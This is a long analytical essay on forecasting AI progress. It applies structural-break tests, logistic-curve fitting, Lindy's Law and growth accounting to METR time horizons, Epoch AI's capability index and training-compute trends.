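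### How much of the fall was overestimation?

The 2018 estimate is 3.5 doublings a year and Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier after 2018 is 2.1, which leaves a gap of about 1.5 doublings a year to explain. This gap can be roughly divided among its causes, because differences between growth rates can be added when they are measured in doublings per year.

Using more models for the same years, as Sevilla and colleagues did, lowers the earlier growth estimate by 0.3 doublings a year, which is a fifth of the fall. Overestimation probably explains at least that much, because this correction still counts AlphaGo and the rapid move to larger clusters as part of the trend. Epoch AI's data for the frontier from 2010 to mid-2020 give growth of 6.9-fold a year, or 2.8 doublings. If that is taken as the earlier trend, about half of the fall comes from overestimation and half from a real slowdown.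 However, the 6.9 figure includes a couple of years after the break, so the true rate before it was probably higher, which would make the real slowdown larger.

The answer also depends on what counts as a change in the world. If developers were catching up with hardware they could already afford, the slowdown was real, but the earlier pace could not have lasted. Nearly all of the gap was then forecast error, even though the 2018 measurement of past growth was close to correct. If spending fell short because of the chip shortage and engineering problems, more of the gap came from changes that forecasters couldn't easily have foreseen. The most reasonable estimate is probably that overestimating the trend caused about half of the fall, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a fifth to nearly all of it.

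## Has capability growth changed speed?

Training compute grew more slowly than the 2018 forecast implied, but the main capability measures, METR's time horizons and the ECI, appear to have grown faster since about 2024. The apparent speedup could be a structural break, a temporary surge, or noise that looks like faster growth from a particular start date. Economists have tests for distinguishing a break from chance, but designed them for much longer series.

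### Testing for a break

If an analyst already has a date in mind, she can use a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. She fits one straight line to the whole series and adds up the squared distances between the line and the data. Then she fits separate lines before and after the date and does the same. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would produce:

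F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the squared error of the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the squared errors of the two separate lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in each line (two, a level and a slope). With 12 observations, F must exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that a series without a break would produce an F that high only one time in 20.

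This holds only if the date came from outside the data, such as the release of the first reasoning model. An analyst who sees a kink in a chart and tests for a break there has picked the date where random variation can look most like a break. If she tested ten unrelated dates at the 5% level, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the chance is lower because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but the problem is still serious.

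Donald Andrews, an econometrician, worked out the correction in 1993. The analyst computes F at every date except those near the ends of the series, typically leaving out 15% on each side, and takes the largest value. She then compares it with the largest values that series without a break tend to produce. For a shift in the average growth rate of a long series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. At a date fixed in advance, chance would produce a value of 8.7 only about once in 300 series. (Trend lines need a table of their own, and for short series analysts often simulate the threshold.)

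In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, with a minimum length for each segment. It then tests whether adding one more break reduces the error by more than searching for a break would by chance. The method also gives a confidence interval for each date, which is wide when the change is small compared with the noise.

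### What a dozen models can show

The trends in METR's horizons and the ECI mostly depend on models that set a record at release, and there have been only a dozen or so of these since 2023. A hypothetical example shows how little data that is. Suppose 12 models appear, one each quarter, and the typical error in each horizon is half a doubling, which is roughly what METR's historical error bars imply. Suppose also that the doubling time starts at seven months and then falls.

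| When growth speeds up | Standard error of the change | Measured doubling time needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through, date known in advance | 0.68 doublings a year | 3.7 months |
| Halfway through, date found by searching | 0.68 doublings a year | about 3.2 months |
| Just before the last three models, date known | 1.05 doublings a year | 2.9 months |

A dozen models are enough to detect a near doubling in the speed of growth if the change happened near the middle of the series. Even then, a true change of exactly the size in the table would go undetected about half the time. An increase of a quarter or a third would usually be missed, as would almost any change in the last few months. Andrews's test usually leaves out 15% of the series at each end, so it doesn't check for a break among the last one or two models.

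With data on a dozen models, it is also hard to tell a sudden break from a gradual acceleration. The difference matters for forecasting because a gradual acceleration might continue, while after a break growth settles at a new constant rate.

Real data differ from the example in two further ways. Models take the same tests, so if the tasks in some range are unusually easy for AI, every model that reaches that range gets a boost. And some models set records partly by luck, so a series of records contains a larger share of lucky scores than a series of all models would.

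### METR's trend, from seven months to three

METR's March 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. It also said that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. However, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, points out that only six data points supported this faster rate. For the update, METR recalculated the trend with an enlarged task suite.

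| Estimate | First models included | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 | about 7 months | 1.7 |
| January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The last row is 2.4 doublings a year faster than the first. New models and new tasks together account for only about 0.15 of those doublings, which is how much the estimate rose when the start date stayed at 2019. The rest comes from dropping the early models. This is consistent with a real acceleration, because a trend that starts in 2019 averages a fast recent period with several slower years. But the headline figure of 89 days depends on the choice of start date and comes from the fewest models.

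The new tasks changed the recent trend more than the long one. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from about 137 minutes to 214 in the January table. If GPT-4's horizon stays at 4 minutes, this correction alone shortens the doubling time between the two models from 5.6 months to 5.0. The effect is noticeable but much too small to reduce the doubling time from seven months to three.

The modelling fix of March 2026 had the opposite effect, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons had doubled roughly eight times between the start of 2024 and the January update, so removing a third of a doubling from the end lengthens an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. The fix probably also explains why sources give two different horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd uses 14 hours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, while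 Lee's list from April gives 12.

The best argument that the faster growth is real is that it continued after METR first suggested it. METR proposed an acceleration in March 2025, using models released up to then, and later models stayed on the faster trend. Because those later models weren't used to choose the date of the break, testing it against them doesn't require the stricter threshold that applies when the date is found by searching the data.

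The size of the acceleration is much less certain. From o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes) to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (12 hours), the doubling time was about 3.4 months. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time between 4.8 and 2.1 months. Both are shorter than seven months, but the first implies annual growth of less than sixfold and the second more than fiftyfold. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that when METR staff call the measurement "extremely noisy", they "really mean it".

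### Where METR's tasks run out

The longest task in METR's suite takes a person about 30 hours, and the best models now fail so few tasks that METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In May 2026, METR reported the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours", and the original chart ended there. A forecaster can't tell from this lower bound whether growth is speeding up. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own capability index and expected a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos, longer than any task in the suite.

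In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the ceiling applies only at 50% success, and that the same tasks still leave a lot of room at 80% or 95%. That is true, but the room at 80% won't last long if growth continues. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours. At one doubling every four months, that would reach 16 hours in eight months.

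Adding longer tasks would let METR's suite measure more capable models, but each doubling of task length might not add the same difficulty among those tasks either. After METR changes its suite, forecasters should therefore compare growth rates only among models tested on the same tasks.

### A re-analysis of METR's data

In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined how METR converts successes and failures into horizons. They fitted four statistical models to METR's results:

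- METR's original method, which gives each AI model its own logistic curve for success against the logarithm of human time.
- A version that METR's Alexander Barry had tried, in which every AI model's curve has the same slope.
- A version that replaces the straight-line effect of log human time with a flexible curve, which can flatten or steepen but never turn downwards.
- A fuller model in which each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on human time, on the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and on a random element.

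The fuller model also allows for correlation between repeated attempts. METR runs each AI model several times on the same task. If those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at six different tasks.

To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on 12 measures. Both of their new models scored better than Barry's version on all 12, and his version scored better than METR's original on 11. For most individual AI models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

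The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, can't account for the fast growth after o1, because o1's horizon was already 40 minutes. The flat stretch could in principle produce a false acceleration, but nearly all of the affected models are from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Switching from the old method to the new one moved some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals but barely changed the estimates for the strongest AI models.

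Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. Surprisingly, when they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the match was almost perfect (an R² of 0.996) and closer than the match with their own corrected horizons. METR's published numbers therefore seem to be a good index of ability on these tasks even where the values in minutes are wrong, which is reassuring for anyone using them to judge whether progress changed speed.

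The finding that growth was exponential holds up most clearly, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. They didn't test whether growth changed speed, because none of the four models uses release dates. They also assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human completion times are sound, although 29% of those times are expert estimates, not measurements from successful attempts. Jonas Moss, in the title of a post they cite, says that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories". Better horizon estimates alone won't solve that problem.

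### Epoch AI's break in 2024

The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so it provides a partly separate check. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best score over time:

best score = a + b × time + c × (time since the break, or zero before it)

Here b is the growth rate before the break and c is the change in that rate. In the best fit, the break falls in April 2024. Using data up to December 2025, growth after April 2024 was about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 uses a different start date and nine more months of data, and the one-point difference is too small to count as a slowdown.

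The date of the change in speed came from a search, so the stricter threshold applies. One way to avoid this problem is to test both rates on later models. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, growth of 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, and growth of 8 points a year gives 159. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. If the error on that score is about three points in either direction, as it is for Claude Fable 5, the old rate of 8 points a year is hard to reconcile with Astra's result.

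The exact timing is less certain. The average rise was about 9 points a year from GPT-4 (126) to o1 (142), about 12 from o1 to GPT-5, and about 15 from GPT-5 to Astra. On these four models alone, progress looks like a gradual acceleration rather than a sharp bend in spring 2024. But with the same three-point errors, the rate between o1 and GPT-5 could be off by about 7 points a year in either direction, so it is consistent with both patterns.

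Epoch AI revisited the question in April 2026 in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tested four capability metrics. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it. This agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than three independent tests, because the metrics all cover many of the same AI models.

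### Was reasoning training a temporary surge?

The main alternative to a lasting change in the rate of capability growth is that developers found a new source of improvement and quickly made the easiest gains from it. Reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Like other post-training, reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so the compute used for it couldn't keep growing at its fastest rate.

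*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. Even then, two years at 3.5 months per doubling would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, a one-off gain equivalent to about two extra years of ordinary progress.

Early in 2026, METR's 80% horizons gave some support to the view that the speed-up was temporary. One reader of the post saw little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope, at a higher level, after OpenAI's o3. Another replied that the 50% chart shows no such slowdown. Todd puts Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it at 80%, which is compatible with both views.

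Mythos then showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Todd said its 80% horizon on METR's tasks would be a key test, and he expected 6 hours if the jump was real. Naam gives a figure of 4 hours, which is lower than Todd expected but still about four times Naam's figure for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

Todd doubted that this marked a new trend. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is unusually large and that Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase in size right away. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's scale, a point Marcus also makes. However, one of Todd's readers noted that those estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. They compare the same data with a different group of models, so they aren't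 a second measurement.

Astra's score is a better test of the surge explanation. If growth in the ECI had dropped from 15 to 8 points a year at the start of 2026, the best score in September would have been about 161. If growth had declined steadily towards 8 over the year, the best score would have been between 164 and 165. The actual score of 166 is good evidence against a sudden end to the surge, but a single model's score can't rule out a gradual end.

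Later data also suggest that growth has stayed fast. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check the scores behind either figure.

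OpenAI has also published measurements that help explain why no slowdown appeared. They show how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training, before any reasoning training. As Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, despite being released almost three years apart. So nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, seems to have come from later stages of training. Pre-training started improving again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

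These figures also have problems. OpenAI says it used only a small amount of held-out text, the models split text into units differently, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible.

If the series is roughly right, the surge explanation was correct about the cause of the acceleration but has so far been wrong about what would follow. Gains from reasoning training may have started to fade in 2026 while better pre-training made up the difference. A forecaster has to decide whether new sources of improvement will keep arriving as old ones run out. The ECI trend can't be used to decide this, because its slope would be the same in either case until new sources stopped arriving.

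### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

Naam objects that problems a computer can grade leave out much of the messiness of ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published charts showing how often AI agents succeed at tasks the companies' own staff give them, with the tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. Naam used the charts to estimate the task length at which the agents succeed 80% of the time.

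He compared the results with 80% horizons projected from ECI scores, using the rule that five points equal one doubling. The projections were roughly 9 hours against OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes (33 times as long) and roughly 6 hours against Google's figure of 9 minutes (41 times as long). The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of a very fast takeoff, was more than 100 times too high by the same standard.

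Naam reached the 16-minute figure for OpenAI by adjusting its published results upward. He allowed for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, since neither is really a failure of the model. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his main conclusions much.

Some of the gap was expected. METR's human times come from skilled people who don't know the project, and a specialist who does might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten would leave it at three- or fourfold. Naam also acknowledges that exponential growth closes gaps quickly, and at one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 20 months. If the gap stayed constant, useful work would arrive that much later than forecast, but this wouldn't imply that the trend was wrong.

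Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% task length grew slowly from June to October is therefore more important than his claim about its level. Google published data for only one period, so the claim about growth depends entirely on OpenAI's data. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report does reach a broadly similar conclusion, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

OpenAI's published averages allow a rough check. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The next table is based on a logistic curve through the middle of these two groups in each month, much as METR does with its own tasks.

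| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth inside OpenAI looks only a little slower than the benchmark trend, but at 80% it nearly stops. Long tasks improved more than short ones on the logistic scale, so the curve became flatter and its 50% point moved much further than its 80% point. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The 16 minutes for October matches Naam's adjusted figure only by coincidence, because the table uses unadjusted success rates. The calculation still shows how Naam can find slow growth in data that OpenAI presents as rapid improvement.

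Which row matters depends on the work. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks is very useful if a researcher can check its answers in seconds, but even an 80% success rate is too low if a mistake could ruin a long training run. Reliability is also Marcus's main complaint about METR's chart. A forecast of how soon AI can work without supervision should give the slower row more weight.

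Neither row describes a fixed set of tasks, which is the biggest weakness in using this data to measure a change of speed. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. People who trust an agent more may give it harder problems of the same length, which would hide progress, or they may learn which jobs it does well and assign it more of those, which would exaggerate progress. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Moving a tenth of all tasks from writing that code to monitoring would raise the average by more than five percentage points with no improvement in the model.

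The scoring method adds more uncertainty. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded and left out cases with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so those successes aren't equivalent to METR's, which models achieve alone. OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so the two reports can't simply be joined into one series.

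OpenAI could settle much of this by keeping a sample of its researchers' old requests and running every new model on it. Until a company does that, Naam's data is better evidence of how far benchmarks overstate reliable performance today than of whether real-world progress has slowed.

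## Can a coming plateau be seen in the data?

Tests for structural breaks are designed to detect changes that have already happened. Forecasters who want to know whether a slowdown is coming often fit a curve that has one built in. Such a curve has the right general shape, because growth can't stay exponential forever. But to be useful, a forecast must also include the date of the slowdown and the level at which growth stops, and data from before the slowdown contain very little information about either.

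### The logistic curve

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. The date t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and y is exactly half of K. Differentiating y and dividing by y gives the growth rate at any moment:

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

The percentage growth rate therefore falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the series has reached. The rate has fallen by only a tenth when the series is at 10% of the ceiling, and by half at the inflection point.

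The ratio y/K is also the fraction by which a logistic curve has fallen below its initial exponential. This shortfall is 10% when the curve is at a tenth of its ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. With METR's factor-of-two error bars, the shortfall is smaller than the error in a single model's horizon until the curve reaches its inflection point. Growing from 10% of the ceiling to the inflection point takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 13 months if horizons were initially doubling every four months.

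The next table uses invented numbers. All three series have a horizon of 10 hours now and an initial doubling time of four months.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 9.4 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| One year ago | 75 minutes | 76 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Now | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| In one year | 80 hours | 75 hours | 47 hours |
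| In two years | 640 hours | 393 hours | 88 hours |

The past values of the series never differ by more than 11%, which is far too little to detect with METR's data, but two years from now the highest series is seven times the lowest.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data by splitting growth into two parts. One part makes the series grow in proportion to its size. The other, the damping term, is a multiplier that reduces this growth as the series nears its ceiling. The first part can be estimated well from early data because the damping term is still close to 1, but the ceiling appears only in the damping term. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same problem in simulated data, where estimating the ceiling from early and middle observations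 alone gives an extremely wide confidence region.

Three perfect observations determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. Even unlimited, noise-free data from the exponential phase would be compatible with any higher ceiling. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data still gets a definite number for the ceiling, but that number comes from her choice of curve.

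The estimation was also tested on simulated data with a true ceiling of 1. Each of the 500 trials used five noisy points from before the inflection. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when the true growth rate was supplied. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the procedure started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is the true ceiling, so the average would have been 1 even if the data had been useless. Nobody forecasting AI has a comparable range to start from.

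Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Forecasters have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections at 14 million worldwide, and the count was at least ten times higher by September 2021. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early.

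### A fit with its inflection in June 2025

METR's 2025 paper considered an S-curve and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's release. This date came from a logistic curve fitted to the 50% horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

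They also fitted a model with two components:

horizon = scale × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Base ability is what a model can do without reasoning training, and the reasoning term is zero for models without it. In the main version, each ability follows its own logistic curve over time. Base ability passes its inflection on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning training arrived, and reasoning training kept the overall trend going. The horizon would then level off too without another breakthrough of similar size.

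The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time one of the curves passes its inflection point, and finally levels off. Because growth in this model only slows, it can't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted two-part model can explain the faster growth because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning models.

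The preprint compares five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and measured horizons. It doesn't state the unit, but only squared minutes makes sense for horizons of this length.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 |
| Two-part model, logistic | Probability of the task results | 203.69 |
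| METR's exponential | Squared error in log horizon | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, flexible spline | Probability of the task results | 511.80 |
| Two-part model, exponential | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 |

The single logistic curve has by far the smallest error of the five, but it is the only one that was chosen to minimize that error. It also has three adjustable parameters, one more than METR's exponential.

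The table contains evidence that the errors aren't comparable. The single logistic curve is a special case of the two-part logistic model, with the weight on reasoning set to zero. If both fitting procedures had minimised the same quantity, the two-part model could not have had a larger error, yet its error is seven times as large. Similarly, the two-part exponential model includes METR's exponential as a special case but has more than eight times its error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the errors were measured on data already used to fit the curves.

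### Minutes or logarithms?

Measuring errors in minutes also affects where the inflection falls. GPT-3.5 has a horizon of about 30 seconds. A curve that gives it 5 minutes, ten times too long, adds about 20 to the total squared error. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original tasks, and a curve that is off by 10% adds 188. When errors are measured in logarithms instead, the tenfold miss adds nearly 600 times as much to the total as the 10% miss.

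A fit in minutes depends mostly on the six models released from December 2024 onwards, starting with o1, and hardly at all on the nine earlier models, which cover more than five years of growth. The six points come from a single year and lie roughly on a straight line in minutes, so they fit easily into the middle of an S-curve, which is where Ge and colleagues' curve puts them.

Whether to fit the horizons in minutes or on a logarithmic scale depends on the measurement errors. Minimising squared error in minutes is appropriate if every horizon is uncertain by about the same number of minutes. METR's errors are closer to a constant factor, and a factor of two is 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 but more than an hour for GPT-5. The logarithmic fit is therefore more appropriate, because the fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain values. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's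 original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and that these determined most of the 2025 results.

The single logistic curve typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, the square root of 27.37. This fit is suspiciously close given how uncertain the horizons are. Some of it may be real, because all the models take the same tasks and their errors are partly correlated, but the curve is probably also fitting noise.

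None of this makes the logarithmic scale the true scale of capability, and if Lewis is right, no existing measure provides one. An inflection point that appears when capability is measured in minutes may not appear on another scale.

### What the next models showed

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single logistic curve, but an upper limit can be calculated from their other numbers. The curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, so the ceiling must be less than twice the curve's value on that release date. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27.37, the squared errors add up to 411, so the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any one model. Its value on GPT-5's release date is therefore at most 157 minutes, and its ceiling is below about 5.2 hours.

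Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, was already close to that limit when the preprint appeared. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, gives its horizon as about five hours. That estimate was too uncertain to settle much by itself. In January 2026, a METR researcher wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. METR measured both on its newer task suite, so the ceiling must be adjusted before comparing them with it. GPT-5's horizon is 1.56 times as long on the new suite as on the old one, and raising the ceiling by the same factor gives about 8.2 hours. Other models may need a different factor, though METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence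 intervals. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so its horizon could still be below the adjusted ceiling. Even METR's minimum figure for Mythos is about twice that ceiling, so the single logistic curve failed within three months.

The exponential that Ge and colleagues criticised was also too low. Doubling GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite every seven months gives about 8 hours for April 2026, half of METR's minimum for Mythos.

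The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so it was too low in the spring for the same reason. It differs in predicting a plateau after that, which METR's original chart can't test because it ended in May. The ECI was still on its earlier trend in September, but this can't rule out a plateau, because two months of growth at that pace is only about 2 points, less than the error in a single score.

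This curve's failure is weak evidence about whether growth will level off at a higher point. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at a 16-hour horizon would be only 1.6% slower than at the start. Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The conference version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats the disclaimer.

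*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, gives better support for the claim of fragility. Moss estimated task difficulty and model ability together and let ability follow four different paths over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. Two others allowed accelerating growth, and the fourth was an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well.

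| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that including models going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, although none of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well. The data therefore fit a forecast that reaches a one-month horizon in late 2027 about as well as one that never reaches it. Moss also warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

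### How long has the trend already lasted?

How long growth has already lasted might show when it will end, even if the shape of the curve can't. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but objects to people assuming that this will happen right when they do their analysis. His main example is the logistic curve from Ge and colleagues, and he also lists UN projections that repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off.

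Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For someone who has no such understanding, he recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for thinking that she has arrived especially early or especially late. If her moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, in which case the time still to come is longer than the time already past. More generally:

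chance of an end within the next s years = s / (age + s)

This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander assumes, with its exponent set to 1. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The formula is simple enough to try with other start dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
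|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's main choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Epoch AI's break in the ECI, April 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, but the answer varies fourfold across the table. His own wording arguably favours the last row, because he says the median time until a trend next changes shape should equal the time since its last change, and capability growth appears to have changed speed in 2024. In that case, the 50% is the chance of any change, including another acceleration as well as a slowdown.

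The assumption that people apply the rule at a random moment in a trend's life is also doubtful. In 2019, few people were asking how long AI progress would last, and many are now. If interest in a trend grows along with the trend, most people who apply the rule will do so late in the trend's life and overestimate how long it will last. They can also underestimate it, for example when a trend attracts attention as soon as it starts to rise.

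The rule applies to time, so it can't be used to predict how high a series will go. Sandberg and colleagues note that an S-curve spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so the halfway level is one of the least likely places to find it. The rule also doesn't provide a growth rate. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would multiply horizons by about 4,000, while doubling every four months would multiply them by about two million. Alexander uses the argument against people who say that AI will never reach some worrying level, but the amount of progress it implies depends heavily on which of those rates continues.

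Air speed records, another of Alexander's examples, show how a long trend can end. By his account, each type of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The last type got to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Ge and colleagues similarly say that AI growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs take over from old ones. Alexander differs from them mainly on what to assume when nobody knows whether another breakthrough is coming.

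The long tail of the Pareto distribution is also a problem. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 5% chance of lasting at least another 133 years and a 58% chance of lasting more than another five. But at recent growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach the limit of the world's chip supply in about five years. Capabilities could keep improving in other ways after that, but a forecaster who knows about this limit is no longer as ignorant as the rule assumes.

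## Explaining a change in growth by its inputs

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can forecast it without relying on the shape of its curve or how long it has lasted. Economists look for these drivers with growth accounting, which divides output growth into a part for each input and a remainder that no measured input explains. If growth speeds up, the forecaster can see which inputs also began growing faster and ask whether they can keep growing at the new pace.

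### How growth accounting works

The usual starting point is a formula for output with two inputs, capital (machines and buildings) and labour (hours worked):

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. A stands for everything that raises output without more of either input, such as better technology. In growth rates, the formula becomes

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + growth of A

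Nobody can observe A, so economists measure everything else and treat the remaining growth in output, called the residual, as the growth of A. For a whole economy, they usually use each input's share of income as its weight, which in the US is about one third for capital and two thirds for labour. They can do this because, in competitive markets, a 1% rise in an input that earns one third of income raises output by one third of 1%.

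The residual is often large. Solow (1957), in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, found that US output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. The other seven eighths was the residual, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called "a measure of our ignorance". The residual also includes any errors in measuring the inputs.

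In a boom, factories run extra shifts and people work harder, so output rises without any more machines, and the increase looks like better technology. Suppose a firm's output grows 6% in a year when its capital grows 3% and its hours 2%. With weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on hours, the inputs account for 2.3 points of growth, leaving a residual of 3.7. If the firm also used its machines and staff 3% more intensively, the true residual is only 0.7. John Fernald publishes a quarterly series on US productivity that includes a correction of this kind.

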